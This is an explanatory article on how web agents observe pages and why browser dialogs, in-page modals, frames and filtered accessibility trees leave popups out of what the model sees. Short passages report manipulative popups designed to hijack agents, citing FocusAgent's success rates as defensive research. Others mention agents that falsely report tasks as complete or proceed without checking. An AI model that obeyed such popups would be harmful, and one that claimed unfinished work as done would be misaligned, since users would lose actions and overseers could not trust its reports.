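# Why web agents miss popups, and what gaps in observation mean for their reliability

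## How a web agent sees a page, and what counts as a popup

A web agent is an AI model with software that lets it read web pages and click, type and navigate in a browser. A user gives it a task in ordinary words, such as finding a hotel in Paris for next weekend, and the agent works through the pages by itself. Popups are a common obstacle. They include cookie notices, newsletter forms, requests for the visitor's location, sign-in windows, and warnings about leaving a page with unsaved changes.

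Different kinds of popups seem much alike to a person at a monitor, since they all appear on the same screen. A web agent knows a page only through its observation, which is everything the model gets about the page at one step, usually a picture, a text version of the page, or both. A popup can be on the screen but missing from the observation, or present in a form that is easy to miss. An observation gap occurs when the observation differs from the real state of the browser in a way that matters for the next action. Popups often produce such gaps, and these gaps matter because an open popup can change what every other control on the page does.

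### The loop

All web agents run on the same cycle, which *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes. The software gathers content from the current page and sends it to a language model along with the task. The model returns an instruction, such as to click the "Continue" button. The software carries out the instruction, and the cycle repeats on whatever page results.

The model controls the browser only through a separate program. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the model Claude returns a request, such as a left click at (512, 742). The developer's program performs the click on a real or virtual screen, captures the result and sends it back. Google's *Computer use* describes the same arrangement, in which the program sends the model a screenshot of the current screen with the user's prompt.

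An agent may not get a new screenshot after every action. Claude can return several actions in one batch, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot request. Anthropic requires the program running these actions to return an image only for the screenshot request. For the click and the typing, the program can reply "OK", which means only that it performed the action, whatever the page did in response. If the click opens a sign-up form, the typed text goes to whatever now has keyboard focus, and the form is visible to Claude only in the final screenshot. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had worked without checking.

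### What each channel contains

Web agents receive a page as screenshots, as a text tree refined from its HTML, or as a combination of the two, according to *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025). An invented example makes the differences easier to follow. When a visitor opens a shop's page for a desk lamp, a consent banner appears in the middle of the screen and covers the "Add to cart" button.

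The screenshot is a grid of pixels. It shows a dimmed page and, clearly in front of it, a white box with a sentence about cookies and two buttons. But a screenshot includes only what the browser has painted in the captured area. Lù and colleagues give the example of a collapsed dropdown menu, whose entries are in the page but not in the screenshot. The screenshot also doesn't mark which shapes respond to a click.

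The DOM, or Document Object Model, is the browser's tree of the elements that make up a page. Written out as text, the shop looks like this:

```html
<main>
  <h1>Desk lamp</h1>
  <p>29 euros</p>
  <button>Add to cart</button>
</main>
<div class="overlay">
  <div role="dialog" aria-label="Cookie settings">
    <p>We use cookies.</p>
    <button>Accept all</button>
    <button>Reject all</button>
  </div>
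</div>
```

This text includes every element, but a covered button looks the same in it as an uncovered one, because the stacking order (which elements lie in front of which) comes from style rules that the text leaves out. The class name "overlay" is only a hint. Lù and colleagues note that the DOM trees of real pages can exceed a million tokens (the word fragments that models process and developers pay for), and they estimate that one 20-step task on such pages could cost roughly $40 with GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. Developers therefore trim the tree before giving it to the model, and may remove a popup in the process.

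The accessibility tree is the browser's own simplified version, made for screen readers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, a test environment built from working copies of shops, forums and other sites, describe it as the subset of DOM elements that are relevant and useful for displaying the page, each with a role, its text and its properties. Playwright, a widely used library for controlling browsers by program, prints one line per element, and in the format that Playwright's *Snapshot testing* sets out the shop becomes:

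```
- main:
  - heading "Desk lamp" [level=1]
  - paragraph: 29 euros
  - button "Add to cart"
- dialog "Cookie settings":
  - paragraph: We use cookies.
  - button "Accept all"
  - button "Reject all"
```

Here one word, "dialog", carries the news that something has opened over the page, and it is there only because the site's developer wrote `role="dialog"`. (The format has a role called "banner" too, but that one belongs to the site's header.)

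Accessibility trees also vary in detail. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) shows two versions of the tree for the same shop-administration page. The richer one lists a button "All Store Views" with the property "hasPopup: menu", which indicates that clicking the button will open a menu. The simpler one lists the button without that property. The simpler version is used because the richer tree takes up much more of the model's input and makes the agent harder to train.

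A fourth channel joins picture and text. Koh, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *VisualWebArena*, a companion to WebArena with tasks that depend on images, had a script draw a box and a number around every element a user could operate, and gave the model the marked screenshot together with a text list. For the lamp shop the list might run:

```
[1] button "Add to cart"
[2] button "Accept all"
[3] button "Reject all"
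```

The model answers with a number instead of guessing coordinates. Zhou and colleagues point out that this numbering reduces choosing an element to picking one of *n* options. It makes grounding easier, which means turning an intention such as "close the banner" into the right element or point on the screen. But the numbers don't show which element is in front. A script that ignores the stacking order would draw box 1 on top of the consent banner, over the hidden button, and so give the model an option to click that cannot work.

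Koh and colleagues tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, on the same 910 tasks with two types of observation. It completed 15.05% of them with a screenshot and an accessibility tree, and 16.37% with numbered elements, a difference of twelve tasks. The gain was largest on the forum site (12.38% to 17.14%), where many small images sit close together and the tree does little to distinguish them. The score fell slightly on the shopping site. These scores are long out of date, but the finding that changing the type of observation helps on one kind of page and not on another is more durable.

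Current products tend to combine screenshots with text or structure taken from the page. Anthropic's browser tool lets the agent read the page's structure alongside the screenshot, according to Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use*, and the agent prompt in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) supplies an accessibility tree with a numbered screenshot. OpenAI offers developers one toolset for screenshots and another for page text. Its sample code for the text toolset shows how a developer's code determines what an agent can know. The program returns all the words on a small form page, plus a list of two controls that the programmer typed in by hand. The page in this teaching example has no consent banner, but if one opened, the model would receive its words and its buttons would not be on the list.

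### The state that the model never receives

The standard mathematics for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it into AI from operations research, with the example of a robot in an office building where some corridors look alike. The process has these parts:

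- *S*, the set of states the world can be in. For a web agent a state is the whole truth about the browser and the sites behind it: the page, the scroll position, any open dialog, any timer about to fire.
- *A*, the set of actions, such as clicking, typing or switching tabs.
- *T*, the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action in the present one.
- Ω, the set of possible observations, and *O*, the function that gives the probability of each observation once an action has led to a new state.
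- *R*, the reward, which in web benchmarks is usually 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise.

At step *t* the browser is in state *s*ₜ, and the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ that "only partially reflects the true underlying state", in the words of *Web-Shepherd* (2025). Lù and colleagues write the agent's rule for choosing as a probability, roughly

π(*a*ₜ | *i*, *o*₁ … *o*ₜ, *a*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁)

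where *i* is the user's instruction and the rest is the history of observations and actions. The state *s*ₜ appears nowhere to the right of the bar. The model chooses from observations and never from the state itself.

An agent can't distinguish two states that give it the same observation. Let *s* be the lamp page after the visitor has dealt with the cookies, and *s*′ the same page with a browser alert on top. If the screenshot omits the alert, both states give the same *o*, and an agent that goes by its latest observation will click "Add to cart" in both. Kaelbling and colleagues say that having a robot perform the same action in every place that looks the same is "hardly a promising approach".

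In this framework, the agent uses memory to make up for what it can't observe. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state, and revises it after every step. In one example, there are four squares in a row, and all but the goal square look identical. The agent starts with a belief of one third in each of the three identical squares, tries to move east (which works nine times in ten), and does not find itself on the goal square. Its belief shifts to 10%, 45% and 45%, from west to east. A web agent can reason similarly and treat a click that changed nothing as evidence that something unseen is in the way. The framework also treats looking as an action, so taking another screenshot can be worth the extra step.

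The mathematics fits the live web imperfectly because it assumes that the agent and the world take turns, so nothing changes while the agent is deciding. A real page can open a newsletter form on a timer while the model is still composing its answer. Zhou and colleagues hosted their own copies of websites to keep CAPTCHAs (tests meant to block automated visitors) and unpredictable content changes from skewing comparisons between agents. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it also removes some of the interruptions that agents meet on the live web.

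### Who draws the popup

Popups that look similar on screen can have quite different origins, and the most useful way for an agent to sort them is by what draws them.

Native dialogs come from the browser or the operating system and are not part of the page's DOM. Three JavaScript functions open the oldest ones. As JavaScript.info explains, `alert` shows a message, `confirm` asks a question with the buttons OK and Cancel, and `prompt` asks for text. The page requests the dialog, but the browser draws it, positions it and pauses the page's scripts until the user responds. MDN's *Window*, a reference page for web developers, calls these dialogs modal because they block the user from the rest of the interface until they close. The Chromium team develops the code that Google Chrome is built on. It advises against these dialogs in Chrome for Developers' *Chromium policy on JavaScript dialogs*,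 partly because sites have used them to harm users, but they remain in use. Native dialogs also include permission prompts for the camera or location, the login box that a browser shows when a server demands a password, the file chooser, and the opened list of an ordinary dropdown menu, which many people would not consider a popup.

In-page modals are popups that a site builds from its own page elements to block the content behind them until the visitor responds. Newsletter signups and age checks usually work this way. Consent banners are built the same way, though some sit at the bottom of the window and block nothing. All of these are in the DOM, so a text channel can in principle include them.

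An embedded frame is a separate document inside the page, with its own DOM. Consent tools, payment checks and CAPTCHAs often load in frames from another company's server. On screen they look like any other modal, but a program that reads only the outer document's DOM finds the frame but not its contents.

A new tab or window opens in front of the original page and leaves that page unchanged. "Sign in with" buttons typically open one. WebArena's observation lists the open tabs but includes only the focused tab's content, so an agent has to notice the new tab in the list and switch to it.

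### Where a popup gets lost

Between the moment a popup exists and the moment it is gone, five things can go wrong for an agent.

1. The software does not capture the popup. Some screenshots, for instance, omit native dialogs.
2. The software captures it, then flattens it or filters it out. If the lamp shop's developer had left out `role="dialog"`, the "dialog" line would vanish from the snapshot, and the cookie sentence and its buttons would read as more page content.
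3. The observation shows the popup and the model misreads it, perhaps taking it for part of the page or aiming at the wrong spot.
4. The popup appears too late, after the software has taken the observation and before the agent acts. The agent then works from a stale observation, one that no longer matches the page. OpenAI's sample code allows for this: it checks a second time, immediately before clicking, that the control is still where the model expected it.
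5. The model recognises the popup and cannot get rid of it, because the close button is tiny, say, or because "Reject" leads to a second form.

To fix an agent, it helps to know which of these five faults occurred. A stronger model should misread less, but it can do little about a dialog that the agent's software never passed on, except guess that one exists. From outside, all five faults can look identical. The agent clicks "Add to cart", nothing happens, and it either clicks again or reports that the lamp is in the cart. Reporting a task as done when it is not is called a false completion.

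### Two senses of observability

Telling these faults apart requires a record of the run. The word "observability" can cause confusion here, because in the decision process it means what the agent can see of the page, while in software operations it means what people can see of the agent. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of how developers build and test agents, addresses the second meaning. It recommends logging full trajectories, including prompts, tool calls, tool outputs and outcomes, so that someone can audit or replay a run afterwards. OpenAI's booking demonstration goes further by letting a person watch the browser, take control, and approve a reservation before the agent submits it.

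An agent's log can be complete even if the agent didn't see everything on the screen. A complete log of the lamp-shop run would contain every screenshot the model received, but if those screenshots omitted the browser's alert, the log would too. A reviewer would then see a sensible click on an unobstructed button and no reason for the failure. Someone watching the browser window would have seen the alert.

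## Popups drawn by the browser, outside the page

A native dialog can be missing from both the screenshot and the text version of the page. While it is open, it can also stop the agent's software from reading the page. To prevent that, many tools close the dialog as soon as it appears, without reporting it to the model.

### Why both channels miss it

Agent software often controls Chrome through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which lets an outside program send the browser commands, such as one to take a screenshot, and receive results and notices of events. Chromium's published definition of the screenshot command includes a setting, on by default, that takes the picture "from the surface, rather than the view". The surface is the image into which the browser paints the page. The browser draws an alert as part of its own interface, on top of that image, so the image doesn't include the alert.

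While collecting training data for agents that operate computers, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *ScaleCUA*, found that a Playwright screenshot left out browser dialogs and opened dropdown lists that were visible in the operating system's screenshot. Selenium, an older library for controlling browsers, has the same limitation.

The text channel misses the dialog because software derives the text from the DOM, which doesn't include native dialogs. mabl, which makes a website testing tool, gives this as the reason its recorder can't capture a tester's clicks on browser dialogs.

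(A popup that does belong to the page ought to appear in a screenshot, though a bug can break even that. As igor, in *Selenium save screenshot does not always capture visible view port*, reported to Firefox's developers, version 88 began to leave an in-page modal out of Selenium's screenshots while showing it normally in the browser window. The modal was back in the test release of version 93.)

An open dialog pauses the page's scripts, including the small scripts that agent tools often run inside a page to read it. According to Nous Research's *Browser CDP Supervisor*, part of the documentation for the agent Hermes, an agent without special handling can't tell that a dialog is open, and its next calls hang or return obscure errors.

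Claude describes a case from May 2026 in *superpowers-chrome v2.1.0*. (The Anthropic model wrote both the post and the feature it describes, at the request of the tool's developer.) A page called `alert` while loading, and every action the agent then tried there timed out until a person closed the dialog in Chrome. A model can infer very little from a timeout, because a slow network or a crashed tab would look the same.

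Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, has this weakness as well. Its documentation lists an open dialog as the first thing to check when browser commands stop working. The user then has to close the dialog by hand and tell Claude to continue. This is workable for an extension that runs in a visible window on the user's computer, but an agent working overnight on a server has nobody to close the dialog.

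### What the tools do by default

Just before one of these dialogs opens, Chrome sends a `Page.javascriptDialogOpening` event to the connected program. The event contains the dialog's message, the address of the frame that opened it, and its type, which is `alert`, `confirm`, `prompt` or `beforeunload` (the warning about leaving a page). The program then uses the `Page.handleJavaScriptDialog` command to accept or dismiss the dialog, and can supply text for a prompt. MDN's *browsingContext.handleUserPrompt command* describes an equivalent event and command in WebDriver BiDi, a newer protocol meant to work across browsers. The agent's software therefore has access to the dialog's full message, but whether the model receives it depends on what the developer does with the event.

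Often the developer doesn't specify how to handle dialogs, so the library's default applies. According to Playwright's *Dialogs*, the library dismisses every dialog automatically unless the program has registered a handler, a function that runs when a dialog opens. This default suits software testing, where a stray alert shouldn't hang a whole series of tests. Registering any handler turns off automatic dismissal. If a developer adds a handler that only prints each message, to learn which dialogs occur, the next click that opens a dialog will never finish because nothing accepts or dismisses the dialog.

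Playwright may accept the warning about unsaved changes instead of dismissing it. *Dialogs* does not mention this exception, but *ferridriver 0.4.0*, a separate library that copies Playwright's rules, documents that without a handler, Playwright accepts `beforeunload` dialogs and dismisses all others. If so, an agent that fills in half of a long form and then follows a link would lose its entries without ever seeing the warning.

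The dialog event does not cover print windows. Playwright suggests detecting them by replacing the page's `window.print` function with one of the tester's own.

### A cancellation that never happens

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a subscription. The account page has a button with this code behind it:

```js
cancelButton.onclick = () => {
  const sure = confirm("Cancel your subscription? Access ends today.");
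  if (!sure) return;
  sendCancellation();
};
```

The agent runs on Playwright, and its developer has not registered a handler.

1. The screenshot shows the button, and the model asks for a click on it.
2. Playwright clicks. The page calls `confirm`, and Chrome announces the dialog with its full text.
3. Playwright finds no handler and dismisses the dialog, which has the same effect as a person choosing "Cancel" in it.
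4. `confirm` returns `false`, so the script stops there and sends nothing to the server.
5. The software takes a new screenshot, which looks just like the first.

The log of this run contains no error because the click worked. The model may interpret the screenshot as a missed click, a slow site, or a cancellation that went through without a message. If it clicks again, the same thing happens. If it treats the cancellation as complete, it wrongly reports success and the user pays for another month. Reading the screenshot more carefully wouldn't help, because a broken button would produce the same image.

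A tester describes this fault on a real page in *JavaScript Confirm method always dismissed*, a post on the forum of the testing tool Robot Framework. The page showed a confirmation dialog before finalizing a set of documents, and stopped if the dialog was dismissed. Playwright dismissed it every time. The tester knew what the page was supposed to do and found the explanation in Playwright's documentation, but an agent on an unfamiliar site has less information for diagnosing the fault.

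### Accepting everything instead

A developer can reverse the default. One version of Browser Use, an open-source library for web agents, accepts every alert, confirmation and prompt as soon as it opens. According to a comment in the code, the browser will crash five seconds later unless the program reactivates the tab after accepting the dialog. Datadog's website-testing product also accepts confirmations automatically, and in Chrome and Edge it types "Lorem Ipsum" into prompts.

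Automatic acceptance works in the subscription example, but it is dangerous when the agent clicks the wrong button. If the agent hits "Delete account" instead of "Cancel subscription" next to it, the confirmation is the site's last safeguard, and automatic acceptance removes it. The dialog may also contain information that would change the user's mind, such as a fee for leaving early. Clicking "OK" doesn't always continue the action, either. If the site asks "Keep your subscription?", accepting keeps it. Testers can tolerate these risks because they know their own site and usually work with disposable data, but an agent acts on someone's real account.

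Browserbase, a company that rents out browsers in the cloud, recommends preventing the dialogs. Before any of the page's code runs, the developer replaces `alert`, `confirm` and `prompt` with functions that return a preset answer. No dialog opens, so nothing hangs, but the developer has to choose the answer before seeing the dialog's message.

When the model can't be asked, automatic dismissal is safer for an agent than automatic acceptance, because dismissal tends to leave an action undone, while acceptance can trigger one that can't be reversed. Some developers divide the dialogs by type. *Add auto-dismissal for alert and beforeunload dialogs (#1075)*, a change to the tool agent-browser, has the software handle alerts and leaving-page warnings automatically, while confirmations and prompts wait for an explicit answer from the agent. The stated aim is to make agents choose deliberately before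 destructive actions. The division is sensible but imperfect, since an alert may report that a payment failed, and sites use the leaving-page warning when a visitor is about to lose something.

### Dropdown lists and replica dialogs

An ordinary dropdown menu, made with HTML's `<select>` element, causes a milder version of the problem. Some operating systems draw the opened list themselves, so Playwright can't capture it. Google lists this among the known issues of *computer use preview*, its sample code for Gemini agents. The agent clicks the menu and the list opens, but the next screenshot still shows a closed box. A model that concludes its click failed may click again and close the list.

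The options of a dropdown, unlike the text of an alert, are in the DOM, so an agent can choose one without opening the list. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives its agent a tool that selects options by their HTML values, and *Avenir-Web* (2026) prompts the model to use a "select" action and never click a dropdown open. The model still has to know the options. A list of countries may display "France" but use the value "FR" in the HTML, and a screenshot of the closed menu shows neither.

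Liu and colleagues wanted agents that work from screenshots, so they looked for a way to include the missing elements in the screenshots. They first set aside the parts of the browser that appear only after a deliberate action, such as right-click menus. Their agents could only left-click, so the absence of those menus did little harm. Omitting dialogs and dropdown lists was worse, because these appear unpredictably in the middle of a task. Their absence made some tasks impossible to complete, which also distorted the evaluation of the agents.

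Liu and colleagues use a script to change a dropdown's `size` attribute, which makes the browser display the options in a box within the page. Other code later restores the original size. For dialogs, their software records the properties, dismisses the real dialog, and builds a visually identical copy from page elements. Page screenshots can then include both the dropdown options and the copied dialog.

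The enlarged dropdown is a good substitute because it is still the real element with the real options, although a taller box can shift the page around it. The replica dialog copies only the native dialog's appearance, and its buttons do nothing. By the time it appears, the software has dismissed the native dialog and `confirm` has already returned `false`. In the subscription example, an agent would see the question and click "OK" on the replica, but the subscription would not be cancelled. The agent would at least know about the question, but it would also have reason to believe it had answered it. Text typed into a replica prompt never reaches the page. The replica also doesn't reproduce the pause, since the page's scripts have already resumed. These differences hardly matter for a plain alert, which has only one possible answer.

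### Giving the model the question

A better fix is to keep the real dialog open and tell the model about it. Hermes does this with a supervisor, a background process that stays connected to the browser and listens for dialog events. When a dialog opens, the supervisor adds its type and message to the supervisor's snapshot under "pending dialogs", and the agent answers through a separate tool. In the subscription example, the model would read the question and accept, and the page would receive `true`.

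If no answer comes within 300 seconds, the supervisor dismisses the dialog so that a faulty agent can't stall forever. Developers can also choose automatic dismissal or acceptance. The supervisor then keeps a record of up to 20 recently closed dialogs and what closed each one, so the agent can learn afterwards that a dialog appeared. But the policy applies to a whole task, so if an agent learns that a confirmation was automatically dismissed and clicks the button again, the supervisor will dismiss the new confirmation too.

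The supervisor has to respond to a dialog before other software dismisses it. Browserbase's connection uses Playwright internally and dismisses native dialogs within about 10 milliseconds, too fast for the supervisor to respond. Nous Research works around this by replacing the page's dialog functions with versions that send a network request to an invented address. The supervisor intercepts the request and holds it until the agent answers, and the page receives the reply as if a person had given it. The supervisor can't run with a browser that offers no DevTools connection.

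Other tools force the agent to deal with the dialog. Playwright's tools for agents, described on another page titled *Dialogs*, do not run while a dialog is open, except for the one that answers it. The rest return the dialog's type and message instead. The agent in *Building Browser Agents* (2025) has a similar tool for answering dialogs. Playwright's tools report file choosers in the same way, and the agent clears those by supplying a file. This is possible because Chrome has a command that suppresses the native file chooser and sends an event instead.

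This approach works only if every tool performs the check. When Claude first added dialog handling to superpowers-chrome, only 4 of the 29 functions that act on a page did so. The tests passed because they happened to use one of those four. When the developer had Claude try the complete system, reading the page's text still timed out. Claude moved the check to a single point that all 29 functions pass through, then found that the software's outer layer rejected the refusal message because its format was wrong. Once that was fixed, the agent received the dialog's text and could close it. Browser-level commands, such as listing or closing tabs, work even while a dialog is open, so an agent can also abandon the page.

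### Capturing the whole desktop

The software can also capture the entire screen, as Anthropic's computer use tool does. A desktop screenshot includes whatever a person at the monitor would see, such as native dialogs, open dropdowns, permission requests and the browser's own menus. Liu and colleagues collected much of their web data this way so that their training examples would cover the parts of the browser that page screenshots omit.

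Desktop screenshots don't help if an automation library has already closed the dialog. An agent that takes them but starts its browser through Playwright, with no dialog handler, will see the same unchanged account page after clicking the cancel button. An agent using desktop screenshots also needs to send mouse clicks through the operating system, because clicks sent to the page don't reach the browser's own interface. Many agents on servers run the browser without a window, so there is nothing for a desktop screenshot to capture.

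A desktop screenshot can miss parts of the page that a page capture includes. Another window can cover the browser, and the screenshot stops at the bottom of the visible page, while Chrome's screenshot command can include the part below. An agent that also needs text has to get it from the operating system's accessibility tree, and Liu and colleagues found these trees unreliable in several ways. On Windows, the tree has no information about layers, so it lists elements even when something else covers them. On Ubuntu, some applications reported wrong coordinates for every element just after starting. On macOS, some controls visible in the System Settings window were missing from the tree.

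### Permission requests and login boxes

Dialog events do not cover everything the browser draws. When Claude went through the DevTools Protocol, it found events for JavaScript dialogs and for the windows where a user picks a USB or Bluetooth device, but none for requests to use the camera, location, notifications or clipboard. A program can only grant or refuse those permissions in advance. These requests also don't freeze the page, so they don't cause a timeout that would reveal them. A page waiting for permission to read the visitor's location may look as if it is still loading.

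Setting permissions in advance avoids the request, but it means deciding before knowing which sites will request access or why. mabl configures its browsers as if the user had already allowed such requests, and gives the location of the data center where the browser runs. This is harmless in a test, but an agent with the same setup that searched for the nearest pharmacy could get a normal-looking list of pharmacies in the wrong city.

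Claude's solution was a script that runs before the page's own code and wraps the functions a page uses to ask for permission. The agent then sees the request as a dialog and decides how to respond. The first version was worse than having no script, because a missing line of setup code made pages that asked for the camera or notifications fail immediately with an error. Even when it works, the script covers only the functions its author thought to wrap.

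The login box that a browser shows for a password-protected server is easier to detect, though not through the dialog event. The program asks Chrome to pause every network request and can then detect when the server requires a password. superpowers-chrome presents this to the agent as a dialog with fields for the name and password. mabl and Datadog have testers enter the credentials in the settings before a run. Claude in Chrome pauses at login pages and lets the user take over, which keeps the password from the model but requires the user to be present.

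### Frames from other sites

An embedded frame from another site causes the reverse problem. A screenshot includes the frame, but text tools can miss its contents. For security, Chrome may run such a frame in its own process, which makes it a separate target, the protocol's word for something a program can connect to. A program connected only to the outer page can't run a script, click an element or type inside the frame.

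The Hermes supervisor handles this by having Chrome attach it to every new target automatically. It then lists the frames in its snapshot, and the agent can specify which one to work in. Frames from the page's own site need no extra connection, since scripts in the outer page can reach them directly. To keep the snapshot short on pages full of advertising, the supervisor lists at most 30 frames and goes only two levels deep into those from other sites. A consent form in the thirty-first frame would be missing from the list, and only a field marked "truncated" would indicate that the agent should request the rest.

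## Popups lost in the text version of a page

Unlike a native dialog, an in-page modal is in the DOM, but the agent's software processes the DOM before the model receives it. The software builds a tree, drops elements that seem useless, writes the rest out as a list, and cuts the list if it is too long. These steps can remove a modal entirely or reduce it to a few lines of text that omit the most important fact, that the modal is in front of everything else.

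### Stacking order

Which element appears on top depends on how the page's elements are grouped as well as on their `z-index` numbers. Smashing Magazine's *Unstacking CSS Stacking Contexts* (2026) compares a page to papers on a desk. Some style properties, such as `transform` or a position combined with a `z-index`, put an element and all its children into a folder. The browser stacks the folders first, then orders the papers only within their own folder. A popup with a `z-index` of 9999 inside a folder numbered 1 therefore appears beneath a page header numbered 2. Even if the text version included every `z-index`, the model would still have to work out the stacking order itself.

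Developers often avoid this problem by placing a popup outside all the folders, at the end of the document. This works well on screen, but in the text version it puts a shop's consent banner after every product, review and footer link.

A flat list makes it even harder to tell which elements are in front of others. *WILBUR* (Lutz, Bohra and colleagues, 2024), an early text-only agent, gave its model a numbered list of a page's controls, headings and text. The paper's sample list from Google Maps has 57 entries, seven of which are a button named "Collapse side panel". A "Map details" heading, a "Close" button, and buttons for transit, traffic and cycling appear further down. Nobody could tell from the list whether a settings panel was open over the map, though a person looking at the screen would know at once.

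Adding positions to the text doesn't always show which element is in front. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for rewriting accessibility trees, gives an example of a bookmark dialog open over a text document. One paragraph starts at (254, 390) and measures 1,411 by 33 pixels. The dialog's "Insert" button starts at (1192, 386) and measures 73 by 34 pixels. The two rectangles overlap, so one probably covers part of the other, but the coordinates don't show which.

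### What the filters remove

BrowserGym, a common framework for testing web agents, removes generic wrapper elements that have no properties of their own. According to *Region4Web* (2026), this collapses related content into flat lists of siblings. In the lamp shop, BrowserGym would remove the `<div>` with the class "overlay", and also the inner box if it had no `role="dialog"`.

*Region4Web* keeps a wrapper if at least two of its branches contain something visible. That rule would keep the inner box, because it holds a sentence and two buttons. The text still wouldn't show that the box is in front, but a model has a better chance of recognising a consent banner when its parts stay together.

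Close buttons can also be lost because many are unlabeled pictures of a cross, and BrowserGym filters out nodes that have no accessible content. For images and links without a name, *Region4Web* adds the image's file address or the link's destination. A file name such as `close.svg` would give the model a clue to what the button does.

Some popups never enter the tree. Web developers can build a component with a shadow DOM, a separate subtree that ordinary searches of the page's DOM skip. Lutz and colleagues built an agent that worked only on the main DOM and couldn't act inside a shadow DOM or a frame. They found that this hurt its success on Apple's site and GitHub, and concluded that many of its failures came from engineering rather than the model.

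This gap is fixable. The browser automatically merges shadow DOM content into its accessibility tree, according to the engineering blog Currents. Browser Use's code, in a copy on Glama, requests the document from Chrome with its shadow trees included. But Browser Use's support for frames from other sites is off by default, according to *All Parameters*, a reference page for the library's settings.

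### Cutting the text to length

The simplest way to shorten a page's text is to cut off the bottom, where a site is likely to have put its popup.

Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues (2025) measured how such cuts affect task completion with GPT-4.1 in *LineRetriever*. On WorkArena, a set of routine office tasks, the agent completed 52.7% with whole trees and 49.1% with a limit of 10,000 tokens, which removed 16% of the text on average. That difference is small enough to be chance. But an average over many pages is little evidence about a page where the missing text was the modal, and Kerboua and colleagues note that no one had established a causal link between truncated information and failed tasks.

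A more sophisticated filter keeps only the text that seems relevant to the task. One version cuts the page into chunks, turns the chunks and the task into numerical vectors, and keeps the ten chunks closest in meaning to the task and the agent's past actions. It completed only 19.4% of the WorkArena tasks. On WebArena it completed 7.8%, against 32.3% for the agent with nearly the full text. This filter probably drops the text of popups, since "Reject all" has little in common with "find a hotel in Paris".

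Kerboua and colleagues' method, LineRetriever, uses a small language model to choose which lines of the tree to keep. The model gets the task, the tree with its lines numbered, and optionally the action history. It returns the ranges of lines likely to matter for the next steps, and the software either deletes the other lines or keeps only their identifiers and roles.

| GPT-4.1 agent's observation | WorkArena success | Text removed | WebArena success | Text removed |
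|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full or nearly full tree | 52.7% | 0% | 32.3% | 3% |
| Selected lines only | 44.8% | 61% | 24.9% | 73% |
| Selected lines plus skeleton | 49.1% | 30% | 30.2% | 24% |

GPT-4.1-mini chose the lines in both filtered versions. The skeleton recovered much of the loss. It should be especially useful for popups, because a "dialog" line would remain even if the filter removed everything inside the dialog.

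Relevance filters can protect agents from hostile popups. *FocusAgent* (2025) tested popups designed to manipulate an agent. They succeeded 73.4% of the time against a GPT-4.1 agent that received the full text, and 1.0% of the time when a filter first selected the relevant lines. However, deleting a popup from the text doesn't close it on the page, and an agent that resists a popup may still fail its task. One agent in the same tests completed 20.0% of its tasks under popup attack and 58.8% without it.

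### Content that exists only as a picture

Text can also go missing because the site never provided it. In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) studied this on a working copy of the *Tiroler Tageszeitung* website, an Austrian newspaper site, which they filled with banners, videos, cookie dialogs and paywalls. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each attempted ten tasks ten times through Browser Use, for a total of 300 baseline runs. Follow-up experiments changed one part of the page at a time, and some also included OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works from screenshots.

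One follow-up tested side banners advertising a subscription. Each was an image inside a link, so a click anywhere on it would have opened the link. Nitu and colleagues first drew a button reading "Order Now" into the image, then tried a real button and several kinds of hidden text. The table gives the number of runs, out of ten, in which the agent clicked a side banner.

| How the banner offered the click | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
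|---|---|---|---|
| Button drawn in the image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real button over the image | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Description only in accessibility attributes | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Ordinary text placed off-screen | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The results suggest that agents using this software preferred controls that the page's structure identified as controls. They don't establish that the agents couldn't see the drawn button. The page header had a "Subscribe" button that served the same purpose, so an agent didn't need the banner. Operator, which works from pixels, ignored both the drawn button and the real one. The Browser Use agents also took in at least some of what was on the screen, since GPT-4o once read a discount code from a frame of a video. A newsletter popup made from a single picture, with the cross drawn in the corner, would have no close button that the page's structure identified as a control.

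The same study shows agents finding popups made of ordinary elements. Asked to summarise the headline article, the agents met one of three cookie dialogs:

- **A footer banner that blocked nothing.** Claude and Gemini accepted the cookies in all ten runs, and GPT-4o in none.
- **A modal that blocked the page.** Claude and Gemini accepted every time, and GPT-4o eight times. In two of those eight runs, GPT-4o looked for another way through first.
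- **A modal with blatantly manipulative wording.** No agent accepted it in any run.

None of the agents opened the detailed settings, which contained the option to refuse. So a text-based agent can handle a consent modal when it can read the words and buttons, but it may do so by simply accepting the terms presented.

### When the site declares its modal

A site can prevent much of this loss. HTML has a `<dialog>` element, and when a script opens one as a modal, the browser puts it in what Chrome for Developers calls the top layer, above all other content and without any `z-index`. The browser also makes the rest of the page inert, which means that a visitor can't click it or reach it with the keyboard, and the browser leaves it out of the accessibility tree. Built this way, the lamp shop's tree would shrink to this:

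```
- dialog "Cookie settings":
  - paragraph: We use cookies.
  - button "Accept all"
  - button "Reject all"
```

"Add to cart" is gone until the visitor answers, so the model can't choose it by mistake.

Developers who build a modal from other elements can get a similar result by adding the `inert` attribute to the background. They can also mark the modal with `aria-modal`, which signals to assistive software that everything outside the modal is unavailable. However, `aria-modal` doesn't block clicks, and its effect depends on the browser handling it correctly.

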